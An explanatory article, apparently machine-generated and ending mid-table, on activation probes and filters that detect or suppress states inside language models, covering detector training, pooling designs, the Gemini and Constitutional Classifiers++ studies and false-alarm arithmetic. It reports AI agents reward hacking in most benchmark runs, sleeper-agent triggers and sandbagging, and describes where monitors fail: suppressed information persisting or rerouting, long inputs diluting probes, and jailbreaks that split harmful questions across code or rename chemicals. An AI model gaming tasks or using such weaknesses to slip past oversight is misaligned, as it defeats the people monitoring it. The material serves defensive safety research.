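# Safety filters that suppress a language model's internal computations, and why they can fail

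## What an activation filter does and what counts as success

An activation filter is a safeguard that reads a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text, and acts when they match a flagged pattern. The pattern may correspond to harmful intent in a request or to the model's recognition that someone is testing it. Some filters stop the output, while others change the activations to weaken the pattern. A developer can also train the model until the pattern stops appearing.

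Google DeepMind already uses detectors of this sort in Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues describe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). It is easy to check whether a filter stopped an output but much harder to check whether it removed something from the model's computation, partly because the detector used to measure the change is often the same one the filter acted on.

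### From one token to the next

A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next token. Nearly all current models use an architecture called the transformer. Later work on model internals still relies on the description of the transformer in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

The model first swaps each token for a long list of numbers, its embedding. The list has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. This embedding starts the token's residual stream, a running sum that every layer reads from and adds to. For one token,

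$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

where $h_\ell$ is the token's activation after layer $\ell$. The attention part of the layer brings in information from other tokens. The MLP part (a small network inside the layer) works on each token separately and transforms what is there. After the last layer the model converts the final sum into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

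Attention gives a model a second place to store information, besides each token's stream. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value from each token's stream. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens so far to set how much weight each token gets, then adds up their values, which carry the content it copies, in those proportions. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change when a new token arrives, so the software stores them instead of computing them again. A filter that edits only the newest token's activation therefore leaves the stored keys and values of earlier tokens unchanged, and attention can still draw on them at every later token.

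Elhage and colleagues note that whatever a layer adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer deletes it. They saw hints that some components delete information by reading it in and writing out its negative. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that subtracting one contribution from the stream also changes later contributions, because every later layer computes its own from the changed stream through nonlinear functions. An edit at layer 20 therefore also alters what layers 21 and up write.

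### Concepts as directions

Most of the numbers in an activation don't stand for a single concept, which makes a filter harder to build. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) surveys evidence that single neurons often respond to several concepts with no obvious connection. One popular explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that models encode more concepts than an activation has numbers by giving each concept its own direction, nearly at right angles to the others. A direction is a fixed vector $r$ in the space of activations. The dot product $r \cdot h$ then measures how far an activation $h$ extends along that direction, and so how strongly the concept is present.

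Researchers first noticed this kind of regularity in word embeddings, where the step from "queen" to "king" is roughly the same as the step from "woman" to "man". Later results are more mixed, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence on both sides. In one study, researchers trained a model on records of the board game Othello and looked for a direction that separated black stones from white, but accuracy was only 62 to 75%. It rose to 99% when they looked for a direction that separated "my stone" from "your stone". The model had a direction for a slightly different concept from the one they first looked for. Other concepts do not fit a single direction at all. For example, some models arrange the days of the week in a circle.

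Models don't represent every concept as a direction. There is plenty of evidence that they represent some concepts this way, but that implies little about any particular one. Lee and colleagues argue that the claim that a concept is represented as a direction has a definite meaning only for a given model, layer, definition of the concept and set of examples. "The harmful-intent direction" is shorthand for something one team found under one set of those choices.

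Four tools recur in this work. A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled activations to detect a concept. The simplest kind computes $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $h$ is the activation, $w$ is a direction, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a score between 0 and 1. Steering adds a multiple of a direction $v$ to the activation while the model runs, giving $h' = h + \alpha v$. Ablation removes a direction or a component from the computation. To ablate a direction $r$ of length one, researchers compute $h' = h - (r \cdot h)\,r$, which deletes the part of the activation along $r$. To ablate a whole component, such as an attention head, they set its output to zero, to an average, or to its value on another input. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to approximate activations as a sum of a few parts, $h \approx \sum_i z_i d_i$, with most of the $z_i$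 at zero. Each $d_i$ is called a feature, and researchers then try to work out what it represents.

Methods that use such directions to control a model are recent. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) introduced activation addition, which takes the difference between a model's activations on two contrasting prompts, scales it and adds it back at one layer. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) named the wider area and applied its methods to honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. A later survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), divides the work into reading a representation and controlling it. An activation filter that suppresses a representation reads it first and then controls it.

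### Why look inside, and what to do with a detection

A second language model can also read the conversation and judge it, but this takes much more computation than a probe, which reuses activations the main model has already computed. Kramár and colleagues built probes that matched the accuracy of language-model monitors with less than a ten-thousandth of the computation. When they passed the 8% of cases where the probe was uncertain to a language model, the combination had a lower error rate than either had alone, though the error bars were wide.

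Another reason to filter activations is that they can hold signals that a reader of the text would miss. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to behave normally when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and to misbehave when it gives 2024. The experimenters computed a direction from the difference in activations between "yes" and "no" answers to the question of whether the model was doing something dangerous. That direction separated triggered from untriggered inputs almost perfectly, even though the experimenters used no examples of the trigger to compute it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes production-scale work at Anthropic, reports that probes and text classifiers appear to pick up complementary signals, so combining them can be more robust than using either alone.

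A probe can also score every token as the model produces it, so the system may be able to step in before harmful text appears. Alfano, Stein and colleagues built such a detector at Reflection AI and describe it in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026). With its threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a language model reading the text. The probe was trained on more than a million labelled passages, so the gap may not be due to reading activations alone. Running the probe on an extra processor slowed the model's output by only 0.6%. In a replay of attacks on the model, the estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. However, this counts an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it at any point up to the end of the reply, and some flags may have come too late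 to prevent harm.

What happens after a detection sorts these safeguards into three kinds:

- **Detect and block.** The system stops the reply, generates another, or sends the exchange to a more careful check. The activations stay as they were. Cunningham and colleagues use a probe to screen all traffic and a costlier combination of classifiers to judge what it flags; the full system flagged 0.05% of production traffic.
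- **Detect and suppress.** The system steers or ablates while the model runs, so that the flagged state weakens, and lets the model carry on writing.
- **Suppress by training.** The developer changes the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, so that the state becomes weak or never forms. There may be no detector left at run time.

Runtime edits and permanent changes can have different side effects, even in a tiny network. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025) compares them in a model that reconstructs colours. Projecting out the direction for red during a run weakened red selectively, but it also pushed activations outside the range the network normally produces. Permanently zeroing the corresponding weights also damaged cyan, the opposite colour, and making the deletion selective required extra constraints.

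### Three claims about success

Someone who builds a blocking filter needs to show that it catches the right outputs and leaves the others alone. For a suppressing filter, success could mean any of three things: that the detector's reading fell, that the model's behaviour changed, or that the underlying computation stopped. Each claim needs different evidence, because one can easily be true while another is false.

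Suppose a model runs with a filter meant to suppress any intention to conceal something, and a user types: "Text Sam and get him to Lena's flat at seven on Saturday. It's his surprise party, so don't give it away." The request is harmless, but the filter's detector fires at layer 30. The filter ablates the detector's direction at that layer, and when the detector is checked there again, it no longer registers concealment. The model then writes a message that still hides the party: "Could you drop by Lena's at seven on Saturday? She needs a hand with a sofa."

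The reading necessarily fell, because ablation sets the activation's extent along that direction to zero whatever else the model is doing. But the computation plainly continued, since the model still left the party out of the message and used a sofa as a cover story. If the model had written only "Lena's, seven on Saturday", its behaviour would have changed, because the message would have no cover story. The message would still leave out the party, though, and nobody could tell from the text whether the model had stopped working out what to keep from Sam.

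Experiments also show that a direction that is good for detecting something may be a poor target for intervention. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that probes could recover how deeply nested a bracket was in small models trained on balanced brackets, yet ablating the part of the activation the probes used had almost no effect on the models' behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines a truthfulness probe and the sparse autoencoder features most closely aligned with it. Selecting features by how active they were as well as by alignment flipped the model's behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as selecting by alignment alone. In *Centered Ablation* (2026), a study of refusal-style interventions near a model's output, the direction that best separated the two classes was the least effective one to ablate.

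Evidence for the behavioural claim has to come from the model's outputs, with a control. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) ablated one direction at all 80 layers of a model, because later layers can restore a deleted direction, and compared the results with those from ablating a random direction. In one half of the data, ablating the chosen direction moved 14 replies out of an unwanted response mode and 2 into it. In the other half, it moved 18 out and none in. The random ablation changed the wording of most replies but preserved the behaviour. This is good evidence that the chosen direction contributed to the behaviour, but 9 replies in the first half and 5 in the second stayed in the unwanted mode after it was ablated, so it did not account for all of the behaviour.

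The claim about computation requires still stronger evidence. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) propose that an edit counts as changing the model's computational state only if later steps use the edited value in the way its meaning requires. They trained models to track a puzzle through a series of moves, writing down the state after each one. Then they altered the internal value of one written state without changing the visible token. This edit met their standard, because the model applied the next move to the altered value in 80% of cases in one version of the puzzle and 91% in another, against about 2% for comparable edits elsewhere in the activation.

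The results for ordinary steering were different. It pushed models towards the right answer on two language tasks, translating into Spanish and changing verbs to the past tense. But the steering vectors were 26 and 77 times as large as the change the models naturally undergo when they do those tasks. When scaled down to the natural size, the vectors had almost no effect. The steered models had reached the expected answer without passing through their usual internal state at the layer the researchers tested. These experiments induced a behaviour, whereas a filter tries to remove one, and they covered only one task and one layer per model. Still, they are a good reason not to infer from a changed answer that the computation behind it has changed in the intended way.

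There are two main ways the detector's reading can fall while the computation continues. Information *persists* when it is still in the model but the detector does not read it. In the party example, it could lie along another direction at layer 30, or in the stored keys and values for the words "surprise party". As a rough parallel, *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that a concept was easier to recover from a model's activations when the prompt told the model to avoid it than when the prompt never raised it. This held even when the prompt described the concept without naming it. The suppression came from an instruction, not a filter, so the result shows only that a model can leave a concept out of its output while still representing it strongly in its activations.

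Information *reroutes* when other components carry it after the edit. For example, an attention head at layer 35 might draw on the user's words to restore what the filter removed at layer 30. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reports a similar effect in models that judge statements true or false. While the model ran normally, some components that detect truth contributed nothing to the verdict or worked against it. They began to support the verdict once the experimenters ablated a core neuron, and their support grew with the strength of the ablation. Researchers call the resulting partial recovery self-repair. A new probe trained on the edited activations may find information that persists, but to detect rerouting, researchers have to compare each component's contribution before and after the edit.

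## Training a detector for an internal state

Every activation filter relies on a detector, usually a probe that a developer trains on labelled examples. The labels usually describe text or behaviour rather than an internal state, because nobody can see harmful intent by looking at a list of activation values. A person or a language model labels a prompt as an attack, or a reply as deceptive, and training finds whatever in the activations best predicts those labels. So what the probe detects depends heavily on the examples.

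### Defining the state and collecting examples

The developer first writes down what the detector should flag. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues wanted to detect attempts to obtain instructions for biological weapons. They used Claude models to generate about 70,000 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, based on a written list of permitted and forbidden content. A definition like this leaves fewer borderline cases than a heading such as "cybercrime", which covers the work of people who defend computers as well as people who attack them.

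The harmless examples in the training data matter as much as the harmful ones. If every harmful example is about hacking and every harmless one is about cooking, a probe can score perfectly by detecting whether a text is about computers. Developers therefore add hard negatives, which are harmless examples that closely resemble the harmful ones. For the Gemini probes, Kramár and colleagues used questions about how a well-known data breach happened, requests to check code for vulnerabilities, and queries from students on security courses.

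A single word can cause a probe to misclassify a prompt. *Sandbagging is linearly separable in transformer activations*, a forum post, describes probes for sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. The probes were right 85 to 90% of the time on newly phrased prompts. But their false positive rates were 3.1% on a Mistral model, 21.9% on a Gemma model and 25% on a Qwen model, and the Gemma and Qwen probes misclassified some prompts that merely contained the word "sandbag".

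McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, took steps to prevent this. They wanted to detect conversations whose text suggests that significant harm could follow, such as requests for medical advice. When they asked GPT-4o for examples, it overused a few telltale words. They changed how they generated the data, then trained a simple classifier based only on which words occur, and dropped the examples dominated by giveaways such as "minor" or "trivial". They also dropped examples that GPT-4o found ambiguous from both the training and test data, so their results are for clearer cases than a deployed probe would have to classify.

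Examples of some states are hard to collect because models seldom show them on demand. In *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple contrasting pairs of statements and on role-play in which lying was useful, then tested them on more realistic scenarios, including one about insider trading. This is a reasonable way around the shortage, but it works only if the simple and realistic cases look alike inside the model. A few real examples can help. McKenzie and colleagues noticeably improved their probes by adding as few as 32 examples from the setting where they planned to use them.

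### Choosing a layer and training the probe

Activations near the start of a model still closely reflect individual words, and those near the end mostly relate to the next token, so developers tend to pick a layer in between. Kramár and colleagues used the middle layer. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80 in a Llama model by cross-validation, which means training on part of the data, scoring on the rest and repeating with different splits. The exact choice may not matter much, since early experiments by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that probes worked about equally well until the final layer. Probes can also use several layers at once, and those in *Constitutional Classifiers++* read every layer.

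The developer then runs the model over every example and saves the activations. The model's own weights stay fixed. Training adjusts only the probe, to make this loss as small as possible:

$$L = -\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big]$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 for a harmful example and 0 for a harmless one, and $p_i$ is the probe's score. A confident wrong answer adds a lot to the loss, and a confident right one almost nothing.

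There is an even simpler method, called difference in means, which needs no such training. The developer averages the activations of the positive examples, averages those of the negative examples, and subtracts:

$$r = \bar h_{\text{positive}} - \bar h_{\text{negative}}$$

Neither method produces a detector that transfers to another model. In the sandbagging experiments, probes trained on one model failed on the others.

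### From token scores to one score

A model produces an activation for every token, but the decision to flag a prompt needs one number for the whole prompt. The simplest way to get it is to average. With $h_j$ now standing for the activation of token $j$ at the chosen layer, and $n$ for the number of tokens, the mean-pooled linear probe computes

$$S_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot h_j + b$$

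and gives the prompt a score of $\sigma(S_{\text{mean}})$.

Averaging token scores works badly when a short harmful passage sits in a long input. Suppose the 50 tokens of a harmful request score +10 each and all other tokens score −1. In a prompt of 200 tokens the average is 1.75, which is above a threshold of zero. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens the average is −0.9994, compared with −1 without the request. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because the averages of harmless prompts differ from one another by far more than 0.0006.

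The exponential moving average probe, which Cunningham, Peng and colleagues proposed, trains in the same way but combines the token scores $s_j$ differently:

$$m_0 = 0, \qquad m_j = \alpha s_j + (1-\alpha)\, m_{j-1}, \qquad S_{\text{EMA}} = \max_j m_j$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the newest token supplies half of the running value and all earlier tokens supply the other half. Three high-scoring tokens in a row, anywhere in the text, raise the running value from zero to 87.5% of their score, and taking the maximum preserves that peak. In the biological-weapons tests, the mean-pooled probe did worse than a separate classifier that used 0.6% as much computation as the main model. The moving-average probe performed between classifiers that used 2% and 9%. However, the maximum can never fall as the input gets longer, so a long harmless document has many chances to trigger a false alarm.

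An attention probe learns which tokens to count. It first passes each activation through a small network, giving $y_j$, and then takes a weighted average in each of $H$ heads:

$$S_{\text{attn}} = \sum_{k=1}^{H} \frac{\sum_j e^{q_k \cdot y_j}\,(v_k \cdot y_j)}{\sum_j e^{q_k \cdot y_j}}$$

The learned vector $q_k$ determines how much weight each token gets, and $v_k$ determines what it contributes. The result is still an average, so a long input can dilute the contribution of any one token. If one token's $q_k \cdot y_j$ is 10 higher than every other token's, its weight is about 22,000 times as large as any other. That token receives 96% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but only 2.4% in a prompt of 900,000.

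Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax probe drops the weights and keeps the highest value in each head:

$$S_{\text{MultiMax}} = \sum_{k=1}^{H} \max_j\,(v_k \cdot y_j)$$

The strongest token now counts in full, no matter how many other tokens surround it. They also tried a compromise that computes the attention-weighted average inside every window of ten tokens and takes the highest average.

McKenzie and colleagues found that probes that used attention or plain averaging beat probes that took a maximum, probably because whether a conversation is high-stakes depends on all of it. Probes that read only the last token consistently did badly in their tests. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues got good results from the last token by first adding a sentence to the prompt that asked whether the prompt contained harmful biological information, so that the model would gather the relevant information there.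 This takes extra computation.

### The Gemini study

Google DeepMind's study, published in January 2026, tested these designs on prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training set had only 3,175 examples, none of them long. The researchers chose their thresholds on a separate validation set and tested on nine further sets, four harmless and five harmful. The ordinary harmless prompts used for training came from one Google product, and those used for validation and testing came from another. Validation used only non-coding prompts, and testing used only coding prompts. A threshold that works despite these differences is more likely to work in real use than one chosen on more data like the training set.

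To make the long harmless prompts, the researchers surrounded coding questions with whole code repositories, until the average prompt exceeded 900,000 tokens. They built the long attacks similarly. The weighted error in the last column combines all nine test sets.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms, long harmless prompts | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
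| Mean-pooled linear | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Exponential moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.4% |
| Attention in ten-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to judge | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

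The mean-pooled probe caught most short attacks and almost no long ones. The moving average and MultiMax caught the long attacks but raised many more false alarms. Attention within windows did well on both long attacks and false alarms, and the researchers selected it for their remaining experiments. Adding long prompts to the training data worked slightly better, but it made training 22 times as expensive. The selected probe had a somewhat higher error than Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a judge, though the uncertainty on both figures is large. It also missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns, so the improvement on long prompts did not extend to every kind of input.

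The researchers also used AlphaEvolve to search through about 2,500 probe designs. AlphaEvolve uses a language model to repeatedly rewrite programs, building on the best ones. The search started from an attention probe and arrived at designs that take a maximum, which gives the idea some independent support.

A low overall error can hide a high miss rate. The plain attention probe missed 88% of long attacks but had an overall error of only 3.5%, because the researchers gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks. That was reasonable, since nearly all traffic is harmless, but the weights are a policy choice, and changing them changes the detector. An earlier version gave false alarms on ordinary traffic fifty times the weight of missed attacks. With that weighting, the window-based probe raised false alarms on 0.2% of ordinary short prompts instead of 0.7%,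 but missed 17% of short attacks instead of 9%.

A cascade softens this trade-off by using two thresholds. If $S$ is the probe's score,

$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases} \text{allow} & S \le \tau_1 \\ \text{ask a language model} & \tau_1 < S < \tau_2 \\ \text{flag} & S \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

The probe decides the clear cases, and only the uncertain ones go to the language model. These are the 8% mentioned earlier, though an appendix gives about 3%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model, the cascade cost roughly a fiftieth as much as Flash alone. The findings informed the probes Google runs in Gemini, but the published experiments cover only the user's input and do not test whether a probe can catch a harmful reply partway through. Kramár and colleagues also state that their techniques do not much reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defences.

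### Rules built from small concepts

When a single probe for a broad category fires, it is hard to tell why. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) detects narrower concepts and combines them with logical rules. Its 23 "cognitive elements" include making a threat, building trust, discussing taxation and telling someone to click on something. The rule for scams that impersonate a tax authority fires when the threat and taxation elements both appear. A developer can change the rule without retraining the detector, and a reviewer can see which elements set off an alarm and at which tokens.

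To collect examples of an element, they gave a model short texts that expressed it and asked the model to think about the element while revising each text. They recorded the outputs of the attention heads across a range of layers, and trained a small network to recognise all 23 elements, using 300 samples of each. Average recall was 95.5% with attention outputs, compared with 82.3% with MLP outputs.

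The main test covered nine kinds of misuse, with 500 harmless but closely related conversations for each. On a Mistral model, the rules raised false alarms on at most 2% of the harmless conversations in any category, and on almost none in most categories. A classifier trained on whole categories of misuse averaged 7% and reached 35% for phishing. Breaking a category into parts clearly helped on this data, but GPT-4.1 wrote both the training examples and the test conversations. Rozenfeld and colleagues also measured a false positive rate of 8.8% on UltraChat, a public collection of general conversations, and 0.8% on a second public collection. A rate of 8.8% would be far too high for a filter that acted on every alarm.

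The rules may contribute to such errors. In most of the experiments, an element counted as present if it had appeared anywhere in the conversation so far. A user who discussed a tax return and later made an unrelated request for a villain's threatening speech could satisfy the tax-scam rule.

### Reward hacking

*Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, applies probes to the model's own conduct. Reward hacking means earning a good score through a shortcut, such as finding the answer key, instead of doing the task. Goodfire examined three open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three benchmarks for AI agents and found reward hacking in 50 to 96% of runs. Its broad definition covers manipulating a grader, but also reasoning about hidden tests and copying a memorised solution after being told to solve the problem independently.

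The researchers found a direction by difference in means, using simple synthetic examples of code. To check what it represented, they looked for the internet texts that activated it most. One described computer makers who design processors to do well on speed tests rather than in normal use. Another described an image-processing model that hid information in its output for later use. Neither is a coding exercise, so the direction seems to reflect something more general than the examples that produced it. Goodfire reports that its probes also caught cases that language models missed when reading the agents' written reasoning.

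*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (Qu, 2026) tested whether a detector keeps working as the model changes. The method learns a compact summary of how a model's activations develop as it writes. Qu prepared the detector on an early version of a coding model, without model-generated examples of reward hacking. Further training then made the model hack more often, and the unchanged detector still found the behaviour.

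### False alarms when harmful requests are rare

Whether a given false positive rate is acceptable depends on how common the flagged state is. Take one million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, and a detector that catches 90% of harmful cases. It raises 90 true alarms. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also raises 9,999 false ones, since 999,900 exchanges are harmless. In general, with recall $r$, false positive rate $f$ and a share $\pi$ of harmful exchanges, the share of alarms that are correct is

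$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

| False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.05% | 90 | about 500 | 15% |
| 0.009% | 90 | about 90 | 50% |

False alarms are less of a problem when detecting reward hacking at the rates Goodfire found. If half of one million runs involve hacking, the same detector with a 1% false positive rate raises 450,000 true alarms and 5,000 false ones, so nearly 99% of its alarms are correct.

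For rare events, a small test set can't show that a detector is good enough. If a detector raises no false alarms on 500 harmless conversations, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.6% (at 95% confidence), or about 6,000 false alarms in the example above. The Gemini study's test set had 33,132 ordinary short prompts, enough to measure a false-alarm rate of 0.05%. It had only 812 long harmless prompts, so a single false alarm among them would be a rate of 0.12%.

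Recall also drops sharply when a developer insists on few false alarms. The best probe that McKenzie and colleagues built caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false positive rate, and the best language model caught 55%. They conclude that neither is enough on its own where a false alarm directly affects users, but that a much higher false positive rate is tolerable when an alarm only triggers a closer check.

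A detector's false alarms are harder to notice when the filter edits activations than when it blocks the reply. Suppose a hospital's security team asks a model to reconstruct how an intruder moved through its network, and a detector for cyberattacks fires by mistake. If the filter blocks the reply, the team knows that something went wrong and can rephrase the question or complain. If a second classifier reviews the case, it may clear the request after a short delay. But if the filter weakens the model's representation of attack steps and lets it continue, the team may receive a fluent report with a step missing. They will have no warning that the report is unreliable, and the model will build on the faulty account if the conversation continues.

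Such errors are also harder for the developer to count. Wrongful refusals appear in the logs and in users' complaints, but to find a harmful edit, the developer has to record every detection, generate the reply again without the edit and compare the two replies.

Editing can also require many more decisions, because a filter that decides afresh at each token makes 1,000 of them in a 1,000-token reply. If each decision had an independent 0.05% chance of a false alarm, 39% of harmless replies would contain at least one mistaken edit. Real errors tend to cluster in certain replies, so the true share would be lower, but a false positive rate measured on whole prompts can't be assumed to hold for a filter that decides at each token. Rozenfeld and colleagues list steering as a possible response to a broken rule, alongside stopping the model and replacing its output, but their experiments measure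 only detection.

### Why a good probe can point the wrong way

In several of the earlier experiments, a direction that was good for detection was a poor one to ablate. This may be because training optimizes a probe's direction $w$ to separate the examples, and the direction that separates them best can differ from the one that later layers use.

For example, let $c$ be the concept and $n$ some unrelated variation, such as how formal the text is. Suppose an activation contains two numbers, $x_1 = c + n$ and $x_2 = n$, and later layers read only $x_1$. The best probe computes $x_1 - x_2$, which equals $c$ exactly. Its direction is $(1, -1)$, but it uses $x_2$ only to cancel the $n$ in $x_1$, since $x_2$ by itself holds no information about the concept.

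Ablating that direction replaces both numbers with their average:

$$x_1' = x_2' = n + \tfrac{c}{2}$$

The probe now reads zero on every input. But the later layers still receive the concept through $x_1$, at half its former strength. The edit has also added some of the concept to $x_2$, which previously contained none.

Difference in means would do better here. If $n$ is the same on average in both sets of examples, the method gives the direction $(1, 0)$, and ablating it removes $x_1$ completely, including its unrelated variation. This direction is a worse detector, because the noise remains. It also isn't always the safer direction to edit, because the method picks up everything that differs on average between the two sets. If the harmful examples are also more technical, ablating the direction will weaken technical content as well.

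A probe can also detect something that merely accompanies the state, or something that later layers hardly use, as in the models trained on brackets. The texts that most activated Goodfire's direction are good evidence of what it represents, but they don't show that the models rely on it when they cheat. To test this, researchers have to change the activation along that direction and see whether the behaviour changes more than when they do the same along a random direction.

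In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked out individual neurons by what activated them and what they added to the model's output, without training on labels. The neurons usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers did, but steered behaviour about as well as trained methods, so a mediocre detector can still be a useful place to intervene. Qu used the same representation both to detect reward hacking and to steer the coding model as it wrote. The steering reduced the hacking while preserving correct answers that the model had reached without hacking.

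## Choosing what happens when the detector fires

A detector only produces a score, so its developer has to decide what happens when the score is high. The system can act on the text the model writes, or it can change the model's activations and let the model keep writing.

### Acting on the text

The simplest response is to block the reply. This requires only that high detector scores correlate with harmful text. The model doesn't have to use the detector's direction, so blocking can work even with a direction that would be a poor target for ablation. The main drawback is that people with harmless requests get a refusal whenever the detector flags them by mistake.

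With escalation, a slower, more accurate model takes a second look when the first detector fires, as in the Gemini cascade. The first detector can then fire fairly often without annoying users. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a plain-language account of the company's production safeguard, compares this to referring a request to a manager.

The system can also discard the draft and instruct the model to write a new one that keeps whatever is useful and leaves out whatever is harmful. Someone with a harmless request may then get an answer instead of the refusal that blocking would have produced. But the user has to wait for a second reply, and the model has to be capable enough to rewrite the draft well.

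These responses suit a detector that looks for harmful output. They are little use when the detector looks for awareness of being tested. A developer who blocks the replies in which the model suspects a test still learns little about how it behaves when it doesn't. A developer who wants to find that out can try changing the activations instead.

### Blocking in production

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes the main case of blocking in a deployed system. Cunningham and colleagues built the system to stop Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An earlier version used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output, and attackers found ways to evade both. Some scattered a harmful question across the functions of a computer program and told the model to reassemble it. Others had the model call dangerous chemicals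 "food flavorings". The input or the output looked harmless on its own, and the attack was recognizable only when the two were read together.

The researchers therefore switched to an exchange classifier, which evaluates the output together with the input. This halved the rate of serious breaches but needed 50% more computation. To reduce this, they added a smaller model that screened all traffic and passed only about 10% to the larger one. The smaller model accounted for about 77% of the remaining computation. In the production version, a linear probe on Claude's own activations does the initial screening instead and adds almost no computation.

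The probe scores each exchange as Claude writes. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the system decides on a weighted sum:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Each $z$ is a score before it is converted to a probability. The final decision still uses the probe's output because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

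| System | Computation, relative to the oldest | Serious breaches per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small model, then exchange classifier | 28% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The 0.05% in the last row comes from a month-long shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, starting on 1 December 2025. In a shadow deployment, a system normally scores real traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges. The 0.05% includes correct flags, so false alarms made up at most that share of traffic. Anthropic estimates that the added computation is roughly 1% of what is needed to run Claude Opus 4.

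The breach rates come from red-teaming, in which people try to break a system to find its weaknesses. A serious breach was an attack that got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the production system and found one serious breach. No attack got answers to all eight questions at that level of detail.

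One breach is not enough to rank the systems. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.03 per thousand attempts, which is worse than the oldest system's 0.019. The reduction in computation is much better established than the gain in robustness. There is some evidence, though, that attackers who get past classifiers receive less accurate answers. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two disguises of this kind to a difficult science exam, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other.

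### Adding, projecting out and capping

The remaining responses change the activation $h$. The flagged direction $r$ again has length one.

A filter can steer the model by adding a scaled vector to its activations, $h' = h + \alpha v$. To steer towards refusal, developers usually set $v$ to the mean activation on prompts the model refuses minus the mean on prompts it answers. To weaken a flagged state, they can use the flagged direction with a negative $\alpha$. Addition is the only one of these edits that can push a model towards a chosen behaviour as well as away from an unwanted one. But it moves every activation by the same amount, however strongly the state was present, and developers have to find an $\alpha$ that works without garbling the text.

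Projection, $h' = h - (r \cdot h)\, r$, removes the activation's entire component along $r$. It has no strength setting to tune, but it also erases a concept's ordinary, low-level presence. A filter that projects out a direction for cyberattacks would remove that component even when a user asks for a one-line definition of phishing.

Capping leaves the activation alone until its extent passes a limit $\tau$, and then brings it down to that limit:

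$$h' = h - \max(r \cdot h - \tau,\ 0)\, r$$

This spares activations in the normal range, provided that the developer knows what the normal range is.

If an activation is $(4, 3, 1)$ and the flagged direction is $(1, 0, 0)$, the detector reads 4. Projecting out the flagged direction gives $(0, 3, 1)$, and capping the reading at 1 gives $(1, 3, 1)$. Before any edit, a component in a later layer that reads along a different direction, $u = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, receives $0.6 \times 4 + 0.8 \times 3 = 4.8$.

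| Edit | Activation | Detector reads | Later component reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 3, 1) | 4 | 4.8 |
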